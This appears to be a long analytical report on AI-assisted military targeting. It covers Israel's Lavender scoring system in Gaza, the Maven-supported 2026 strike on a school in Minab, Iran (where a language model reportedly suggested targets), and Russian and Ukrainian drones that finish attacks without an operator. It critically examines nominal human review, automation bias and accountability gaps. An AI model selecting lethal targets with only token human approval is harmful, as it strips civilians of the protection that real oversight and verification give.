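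The army seems to have had time for a longer check. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken about 6,200 hours, or less than two working weeks for 100 officers. If B. approved 60 names a day, for example, the voice checks took only 20 minutes a day. Even in a hurried war, officers could probably have opened more of the files if their commanders had wanted them to.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed in error. With a sample of 300 names, the usual 95% margin of error would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The larger problem is that staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, whereas the legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group or is taking part in the fighting. Lowering the threshold after the check would probably have raised the error rate too.

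The 3,700 also can't serve as a count of people killed by mistake, because some of them may never have been struck and the figure leaves out relatives, neighbours and people killed in strikes after the target had left. Multiplying the limit on civilian deaths by the length of the list would overstate the toll. Even the lower reported limit of 15 would give 555,000 deaths, far above any count of the dead in Gaza. The limit was the most civilian deaths that officers could accept in a strike on a junior target, not the number who died in each one, and the army probably did not bomb everyone on the list.

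An average accuracy of 90% is also a poor guide to whether Lavender was right about a particular man. If it was right about 95% of the 30,000 people with the highest scores and 69% of the other 7,000, it would still have averaged 90%. An officer who knew that a name had barely passed the threshold would have had good reason to look further.

Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors. According to B., most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, who would pass the check as easily as a militant. The share of wrong targets caught, as used in the earlier calculation on reviews, was probably close to zero.

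One intelligence source defended the practice, arguing that in war there is no time to incriminate every target, so it made sense to save officers' time for investigating senior commanders and accept the margin of error for the rest. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving officers might well have made more mistakes than Lavender, but nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without it. The army could also have used Lavender to suggest names while still requiring someone to read the evidence.

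### The army's reply

The IDF wrote in its reply to the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of operatives eligible for attack. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) gives a fuller account, in which an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

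| Stage | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a name | Lavender scores nearly everyone in Gaza | A database connects intelligence that analysts have already assessed |
| Confirming it | For a junior target, an officer checks that the person is a man | An analyst verifies the target independently and a second officer approves it |
| Weighing civilian harm | A fixed limit applies to all junior militants | Each strike gets its own assessment, never one by category |
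| Choosing a weapon | Junior targets get unguided bombs | Planners choose for each target, and the clear majority of munitions are guided |

The army mostly described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if wartime practice departed from the written rules. In that case, the rules would show that the army knew what a proper check involved.

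The officers and the army contradict each other on whether the army had software that scored people, and the evidence favours the officers. The army told the Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. According to Abraham, the presenter said that staff rank the results and set a threshold. A separate NZ Herald report also describes Lavender as giving a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

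Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army used a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", but it confirmed no other technical details. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data included figures for each of 620 blocks of Gaza, which matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain where the data came from or how the army used it, but the data fits the officers' description of estimating how many people were in a house from old lists.

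There is much less outside evidence on how officers reviewed the names. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000, but only one officer, describing their own work, gave the figure of 20 seconds. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). In the army's favour, the Unit 8200 lecturer also stressed that people "of flesh and blood" take the decisions, and the officers said that Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool before the sweeping approval. But some of the officers were admitting their own part in killing families, and people rarely invent such admissions.

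Neither side denies that the army wanted many targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites an army statement about producing them on a large scale.

### New testimony and few investigations

+972 Magazine reported in June 2025 that the army was declaring neighbourhoods empty before bombing them, using an algorithm it knew was inaccurate, and that hundreds of civilians had died in the preceding weeks. If the report is right, the problem with estimating who was at home continued past the first months of the war.

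In June 2026 the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper concluding that Israel's use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. They explain it in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Their description of the data behind Lavender relies on earlier journalism, so the paper is better evidence of how the law applies to the reported facts than of whether those facts are true.

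The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) uses Lavender to question the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment, arguing that the volume of targets reduced oversight to a formality. It also links the system to about 72,000 civilian casualties in the war's first 15 months. That number looks unreliable. According to Ben Daniel, the Gaza Health Ministry's death count did not reach 72,000 until February 2026, and that count included everyone killed, not only civilians. It is not known how many of those people died because of Lavender.

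More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's term for expected civilian casualties. Abraham and Szor (2026) present the film as the testimony of those responsible. Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026) describes anonymous interviews with intelligence officers and soldiers involved in the war. According to Screen Daily, the film mentions an acceptable error rate of 15%. This differs from the 10% figure from 2024 and may refer to something else.

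The IDF categorically rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify whether the anonymous witnesses had served in the army. Ben Kimon (2026), in *‘Blood libel’*, reported that within days the chief of staff ordered a legal review and an inquiry into whether the film had used classified material. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*, reported that the inquiry was also examining testimony from Unit 8200. The inquiry is consistent with the army's doubts about the witnesses, but it suggests that the army took seriously the possibility that some of them had been insiders.

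In August 2026, the military announced its first criminal investigations into troops' conduct in the Gaza war (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). They concern the killing of a five-year-old girl and her family, and of 15 paramedics, not the target lists. According to Common Dreams, the Hind Rajab Foundation, which campaigns for prosecutions, pointed out that 88% of publicly reported Israeli inquiries into alleged crimes in Gaza had closed without a finding of wrongdoing or had no reported outcome, and that only one had led to a prison sentence. No court appears to have ruled on whether the reported way of approving Lavender's targets was lawful.

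### What the approving officer decided

On both accounts, an officer approved the name and a pilot released the weapon for each strike, so the condition on positive action is met, at least formally.

Whether the approval was also a decision depends on what could have led the officer to refuse. If the officers' account is right, the officer could have refused because the voice was a woman's or because the estimate of civilian deaths was too high. Nothing in the 20 seconds could have revealed that the man was a teacher using a militant's old phone. The officer judged whether the voice was male and relied on Lavender's classification of its owner as a fighter. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people who cannot see the evidence catch few mistakes, but even a perfectly sceptical officer would have had no information here with which to check that classification.

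The people who accepted the 90% result and set the threshold had already made the more important decision. They chose a class of people to attack, much as the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, and judged tens of thousands of people at once without looking at most of them. Additional Protocol I's presumption of civilian status sets no percentage for doubt, so a lawyer could argue that 90% is enough. It is much harder to argue that a voice check was everything feasible to verify the target when the raw intelligence was available.

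The process the officers described fails the condition on information in two other ways. The approving officer did not know why Lavender had flagged the man, and hours later might not know whether he was still at home. If there were a 90% chance that he was a militant and an 80% chance that he was still there, the strike would have had only a 72% chance of killing a militant, but the danger to the family next door would have been no lower. A fixed limit on civilian deaths does not change with that probability or with the man's role, whether he was a cook or a rocket engineer.

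Under the army's account, an analyst who had examined the sources behind a suggestion would probably know enough about why the man was a target, and the commander would weigh the man's importance against the expected harm. The army could support this account, without naming anyone, by publishing how long analysts kept files open and how often they rejected a suggestion.

Better information would not have prevented all of the deaths, though. Yuval Abraham, co-director of *NAZA*, told Screen Daily that mistakes were not the main issue, because the army had killed civilians "in a calculated way, with full knowledge". If an officer correctly identifies a junior militant and counts ten relatives in the house, then approves the bomb, the decision is informed but may still be disproportionate. If it is, somebody has to answer for it.

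Accountability was weak at every stage the officers described. Relatively junior officers added names to the tracking software, while more senior people set the thresholds and limits. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts, so a commander might not have known that a target was based mainly on a score. Because officers did not check who had died in strikes on junior targets, the army had no routine way of discovering which of those strikes were mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model during operations. Without such checks, the same kind of error could recur for weeks, and nobody would have to explain it.

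### Why rules on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not carry out attacks. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock places it at an earlier stage, whose results go into the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes Lavender and the Gospel as decision-support systems. A treaty banning all autonomous weapons could still allow Lavender, because it supplied targets for ordinary aircraft and bombs under human command. The same would be true of the software that US forces used in their 2026 war with Iran.

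This gives armies an incentive to add a nominal human step. An army that connected Lavender directly to armed drones would have an autonomous weapon and fall under the new rules. Even if the same people died, it could avoid those rules by putting an officer in between to press a button every 20 seconds, because Lavender would then count as a decision-support system.

Negotiators could try to close the gap by widening the definition to any software that influences the choice of target. But that would cover maps, translation tools and spreadsheets, and armies would have good reason to object. Negotiators could also treat a system as autonomous when the human approval isn't genuine. That is closer to the real problem, but inspectors couldn't check the approval by examining the weapon. They would have to watch what officers do in an office, and few armies would allow that.

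Existing law still applies to whoever plans or orders the strike. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36 considers this insufficient and calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until they have agreed on rules. The rules it proposes, which are separate from those on autonomous weapons, would keep AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death, let people refuse to have their personal data used for targeting, and require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

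The word "primary" makes Article 36's rule stricter than the IDF's, which only forbids relying "solely" on Lavender. On a literal reading, an officer who adds a voice check to Lavender's score has not relied solely on the score. But the check adds almost nothing, so the score would still be the primary basis for the strike, and Article 36's rule would forbid it. The rule would be harder to apply if an analyst had spent ten minutes reviewing a file that the software had also put together.

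The army argues that its tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error, and a complete halt would give up that benefit where it exists. Article 36 replies that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. The officers' accounts from Gaza, if true, support that reply. Article 36's demand for traceability would be useful even to those who reject a halt. If an army had to record what the software proposed, which evidence the officer opened and why the officer agreed, an investigator could later tell whether the officer had evaluated the proposal or merely approved it.

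## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day, a little below the rate the Israeli army reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. On the opening day, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

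Planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on a digital map, which outlines possible targets in yellow and shows schools, hospitals and other no-strike places in blue. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven found a target nobody knew about, or merely that it displayed one analysts had listed years earlier.

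Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, although the company and the Pentagon were disputing the terms of its use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* credits Maven as a whole with more than 1,000 "strike options". Neither outlet attributes its figure to a named official, and both figures are close to the number of targets struck that day, so reporters may have confused targets suggested with targets struck.

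Officials have confirmed in general terms that AI made planning faster. Defense One (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said AI can help planners do hours or days of work in seconds. A Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Neither statement covers how many targets the software proposed, how it ranked them, how long staff spent on each or how many they rejected.

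Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* give the best description of the human review, though they describe how they expect it to work and did not claim to have watched it in February. A target chosen in advance would probably come from a list that the United States has built over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would look at the target again and send anything odd for closer analysis by image-recognition software.

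### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that documents civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school had just begun calling parents to collect their children, and some parents died when they came. Specialists identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

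The school building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A Reuters investigation, republished in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website for years, with photographs of girls in class and at play.

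US targeting data still listed the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on the inquiry, Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the main target database. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, likewise describes officers reportedly using the agency's data without checking it against current imagery.

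According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, one analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

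In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) treats the analyst's warning as ignored and notes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The press accounts better support the explanation that nobody could see the warning, which would point to a badly designed system rather than a bad decision by someone who read and dismissed it. The accounts don't excuse the reviewers, who had several chances to notice the school themselves.

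The age of the imagery can't fully explain why reviewers missed it. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had been up for about three years, and the playground was visible from space. Unless the images were too poor to show either, a careful look at them should have raised doubts. It seems more likely that reviewers confirmed the existing label without re-examining the building. If so, each review updated the file's date without adding newer evidence.

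Many details come from unnamed sources, but the accounts agree that the data was old. If they are right, this attack fails Article 36's condition on information. The attack meets the condition on positive action, because somebody ordered the strike and a crew at sea launched the missiles. The crew probably knew little more than the coordinates. Additional Protocol I's rule on doubt would have protected the school if reviewers had realised it was one, but nobody who approved the strike appears to have had any doubt.

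### Whether AI contributed

Nobody has shown that AI chose the school as a target or mistook it for a military building. The site was apparently in the database long before the war, and Semafor's sources blame human error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which is critical of AI targeting, accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence.

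An indirect contribution from AI is harder to rule out. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes well beyond this evidence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

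Palantir's account of its software and the investigators' account of the people using it could both be correct. If staff assumed that Maven would warn them about old data when it had no such function, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the data had been checked. The laboratory experiments did not test this form of automation bias. It also differs from the reported use of Lavender in Gaza, where the software made the classification. In Minab, people had classified the building, and the software may have made others less likely to question that classification.

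Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven letting the targeting process move faster than humans can validate its steps. This is plausible for a target that appears during the war, but Minab is weak evidence for it because the mistake survived for roughly a decade, including several peacetime reviews, when nobody had to approve 1,000 targets in a day. Time pressure can explain why the last check failed, but not why the earlier ones did. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof therefore has good reason to hold the institution responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

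### How a correct file becomes wrong

A target file records what an analyst knew on a particular day. The analyst who first listed the Minab compound may have been entirely right, because the building did belong to the base in 2013. If a share *h* of listed sites changes use each year, the share of files that are out of date after *t* years is

$$1-(1-h)^t$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sites change use each year and that analysts last properly checked a list of 1,000 targets seven years ago. About 68 of the files would now be wrong, even if the analysts made no errors when they wrote them. If they had checked the list a year ago, only about 10 would be wrong. Some of the changed sites would be empty or have a different military use, but others would be homes, clinics or schools.

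Software that turns such a list into a strike plan within minutes removes some of the time in which people used to discover outdated files, though it doesn't change how many there are. When planning took several days, a new satellite image might arrive, or a colleague who knew the area might object. Software can speed up matching weapons to targets much more easily than it can determine who entered a building this week. It could also make the process safer if commanders gave the hours saved to the people checking the evidence. In the Iran campaign, commanders seem to have used much of that time to strike more targets.

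Properly checking the first day's list would have been a large but manageable job. If each target took an hour, 100 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. An attacker who starts a war has some choice over when, so fixed targets for the opening day should be the easiest to check. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Bloomberg reports that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, which left staff much less time than in earlier conflicts.

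Commanders could still have struck fewer targets on the first day, or postponed those with the oldest evidence. Delay is risky when the target is a missile launcher, which may move or fire before anyone hits it, but a building that has stood in the same place for more than ten years will usually still be there the following week.

### What a check would involve

In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, lists the basic questions: whether the place is still a military target, whether civilians are inside even if it is, and what the attackers will do about those civilians. Bryant thinks nobody dealt with these questions at Minab.

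To answer these questions, an intelligence analyst would first check when the evidence was collected, rather than when the target was last approved. An imagery analyst would then compare a recent picture with the old one, looking for new walls, gates, paths and playgrounds. Someone else would search maps, business listings and local websites, and look for colleagues' notes in databases that don't feed into the main one. If people use the building daily, the team would also want to know who goes in and when. A lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm would review the results, and the commander would remove or suspend the target if doubt remained.

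The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a search for the school's website seems to have been feasible. The check would have mattered even if officers had aimed only at the base. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, which included the school and several buildings in the compound. A commander who knew that children were next door could have chosen a smaller weapon or struck those buildings at night, when the school was empty. Surprise may have been a reason to attack in the morning, but a commander who did not know about the children could not have weighed it against the risk to them.

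Vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the intelligence for Minab.

The Pentagon under Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. According to Bloomberg, fewer than 20 such specialists were left in the whole department, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. A full team might have missed the school too, particularly if it had relied on the same database. But it would have had a specific duty to look for civilians, while other staff were under pressure to complete the list.

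Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information, and commanders have tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

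These are sensible changes, and software can compare thousands of old and new images without fatigue. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. A person has to do that, so a warning about a school could again remain in one system while planners rely on another, as happened in 2019. Staff may also trust the new function too much. If it caught 60 of the 68 outdated files in the earlier example, a reviewer who treated every unflagged file as safe would approve the other eight. The Pentagon would need to test the function on sites with known changes and tell reviewers how many it misses. Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60%, and below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, though the current version may be much better.

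### Who has answered for it

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a military assessment had pointed within two weeks to an American missile, and that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. According to Egypt Independent, an official later told reporters that Central Command had received the findings in April but wanted to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The table compares public statements, most collected by Airwars, with what unnamed officials told the press.

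| Period in 2026 | US officials in public | Unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | President Trump says that Iran did it, then that he does not know enough | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible |
| April | Hegseth tells Congress that the strike "remains under investigation" | Investigators have given Central Command their findings |
| May to July | Cooper testifies that the incident "correlated" with a US strike and that the inquiry is nearly finished | The delay is due to failures that went back years |
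| September | The Pentagon still describes the incident as under investigation | The full report has been all but complete for months |

Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them in late September, nearly seven months after the strike. No disciplinary action or compensation for the families had become public by early October, and there has been no sign of either since. By contrast, after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the Pentagon released a detailed report within seven weeks, and the United States eventually paid the victims' families.

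Once its own investigators had attributed the strike to a US missile, the government could have acknowledged it and compensated the families while the Pentagon worked out which office had failed to update the file. The delay in releasing the full findings may have an innocent explanation, since ten years of database entries take longer to investigate than seven minutes on a ship, and some of the findings are probably secret.

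Hegseth's main public defence was that "we never target civilians", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This addresses only deliberate killing, which is not among the reported findings. An armed force can break its duty to verify targets without intending to harm civilians.

The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes. Nothing in the public evidence about Minab contradicts this. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September replied that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports their view, because people apparently approved this target repeatedly without learning what it was. The case also suggests that removing AI from the process would not be enough, since the wrong information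 came from people and an old database.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Few commanders would halt a whole campaign because of one strike, but a narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days that the cause was "obviously old info". Central Command could then have paused strikes on every building identified from imagery several years old until an analyst had looked at a new image. Most of the 13,000 targets had not yet been hit. The public evidence does not show whether anyone rechecked them.

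## Drones that finish an attack without their operator

The information behind the Minab strike had been wrong for about ten years before the missile launch. Some drones now flying in Ukraine complete their attacks when nobody can contact them any more, so information can also go out of date after launch. How much this matters depends on what a person chose beforehand. The operator of a lock-on drone such as the American Switchblade picks one vehicle, while the crew of a searching drone such as the Israeli Harpy gives it only a target profile and an area.

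### Locking on to one target

The Molniya is a Russian drone made of foam and plywood that originally cost about $300. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the operator watches the camera picture, designates a target and locks on. Software then follows whatever stands out there by contrast and movement, and keeps the drone on course towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025.

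The software follows a target without identifying it as, say, a truck or a tank, so it may drift onto something that looks similar in the picture. Another Russian drone, the Lancet, had a similar problem. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

Ukrainian companies are developing similar guidance as separate software that fits many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One module, the TFL-1, costs between $50 and $100, and about 20 brigades use it. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches all hit their targets, but a pilot in a brigade that used the module in combat said that only about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Both samples are tiny,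 but a module would probably do worse at the front than on a test range. The software usually takes over in the final several hundred metres (Litnarovych, 2026). Short-range quadcopters got this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that fly much further followed in 2026 (Trench Art, 2026).

The best known of these longer-range drones is the American-made Hornet. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) gave the 10,000 figure for the three months to early September and put the drone's range at more than 200 kilometres. Besides following a target, the Hornet's software highlights objects in the picture and ranks them, and an operator approves one, according to United24 Media, citing the German newspaper Bild. If weather, terrain or jamming then breaks the connection, the drone can complete the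 attack without the operator (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

With either drone, the operator's part is to choose one target while looking at it. But the Hornet's operator is also reviewing a machine's recommendation, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that such a review is only as good as the evidence on the screen. United24 Media reports that the Azov corps, which flies Hornets, says high-resolution video lets its operators tell military targets from civilian traffic. That is plausible for an army truck with soldiers in the back, but less so for some of the vehicles Ukraine has been hitting. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* confirmed the locations of 28 attacks and listed fuel carriers, closed-trailer trucks and military trucks as the most common targets. No camera can show whether a closed trailer holds shells or groceries, so the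 operator would need information about the truck from another source.

The campaign has worked militarily. Drones have struck trucks, railway wagons and vessels up to 150 miles behind the front, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. A deputy commander told NV (2026) that the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week, though NV withheld the number for security reasons.

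It is harder to tell how often an operator approved the target. Rozouvan's source said that most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", and Janes's reference work describes the drone as detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. Neither statement establishes whether a human approved the targets. A software change could also turn the same aircraft from a lock-on drone into a searching drone.

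### Searching for a target

Reports of the first attack by a drone that searches for its own target have appeared for years. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Its report did not show that any Kargu-2 in Libya had selected its own target or killed anybody, though many newspapers took it to mean that a robot had killed people on its own.

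A claim about Ukraine has similar gaps. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them in "Terminator mode". Kyiv has not confirmed this. According to the article, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which seems to conflict with the defence ministry's certification of the TFL-1.

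The evidence is better for the V2U, a Russian drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine brought down in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contacting an operator. They carried a small Nvidia computer running a neural network that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

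CSIS's most alarming example is weaker evidence than the rest of its case. In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still contained mobile-network modems, so an operator might have redirected the drones in May.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that software would then pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which were transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

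The missing antennas prove only that nobody was steering, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The code is stronger evidence. Investigators said the drone's computer was unencrypted and its software showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Nvidia products. The account of the code comes from only one side in the war, but I would be surprised if it were wrong about the basic design.

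The drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station, so the three deaths may be due more to poor navigation than to a bad choice of target. Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also leave out that people picked the petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks. If so, the search area was small and the target profile precise, but the profile described civilian objects, and limiting the area or time of an attack on civilian objects does not make it lawful.

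Ukraine has tested a searching drone too. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, said that a drone that chooses targets without a radio link had taken part in strikes on occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The tests supersede an earlier CSIS finding, repeated by The Decoder, that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. Both sides use lock-on drones in large numbers, but the public evidence for searching drones consists of trials and a few recovered models.

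With a searching drone, the last human act is the launch, before anyone knows which object it will strike.

### How information ages after launch

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots five military trucks parked beside a road, and there is a 30% chance in any given hour that they drive off. If an operator locks a drone onto them from 600 metres away and it flies at 30 metres a second, it hits 20 seconds later. The chance that the trucks leave in that time is about 0.2%, but a bus might still pull up alongside them. The operator can steer away while the link holds, as the NATO pilot did in 1999 when a church came into view, but nobody can do so once the link fails.

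A searching drone that flies 200 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes two hours to reach the same road. There is a 51% chance that the trucks have gone by then. If the sighting was already three hours old at launch, the chance rises to 83%.

The drone will go on searching whether or not they are there. Suppose that *n* civilian trucks pass through the search area and that each has a chance *p* of matching the target profile by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is

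$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 50 civilian trucks and a 1% chance for each, this comes to about 39%. With 10 trucks it is about 10%.

A drone with a single warhead might find a military truck before it mistakes a civilian one for a target. Article 36 points out that for such a weapon the odds depend on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. They also depend on how many military ones are left. Suppose the software recognises each of the five military trucks 90% of the time, and the drone meets all the vehicles in random order and strikes the first match. While the five are still there, it has about a 9% chance of hitting one of the 50 civilian trucks. After they leave, any match is a civilian truck, and the chance rises to 39%.

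| Age of the sighting when the search begins | Chance that the military trucks have left | Chance that the drone hits a civilian truck |
|---|---|---|
| Just made | 0% | 9% |
| Two hours | 51% | 24% |
| Five hours | 83% | 34% |

The drone is equally accurate in every row, and only the commander's information gets worse. These numbers are invented, and neither army has published real error rates, but the pattern would hold for any weapon that keeps searching after its intended target has left.

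### What limits can do

The formula also explains why people who want to regulate these weapons keep proposing the same few limits. The ICRC would restrict the types of target, the geographic scope, the duration and the scale of use. Negotiators in Geneva discussed wording on such limits in September 2026.

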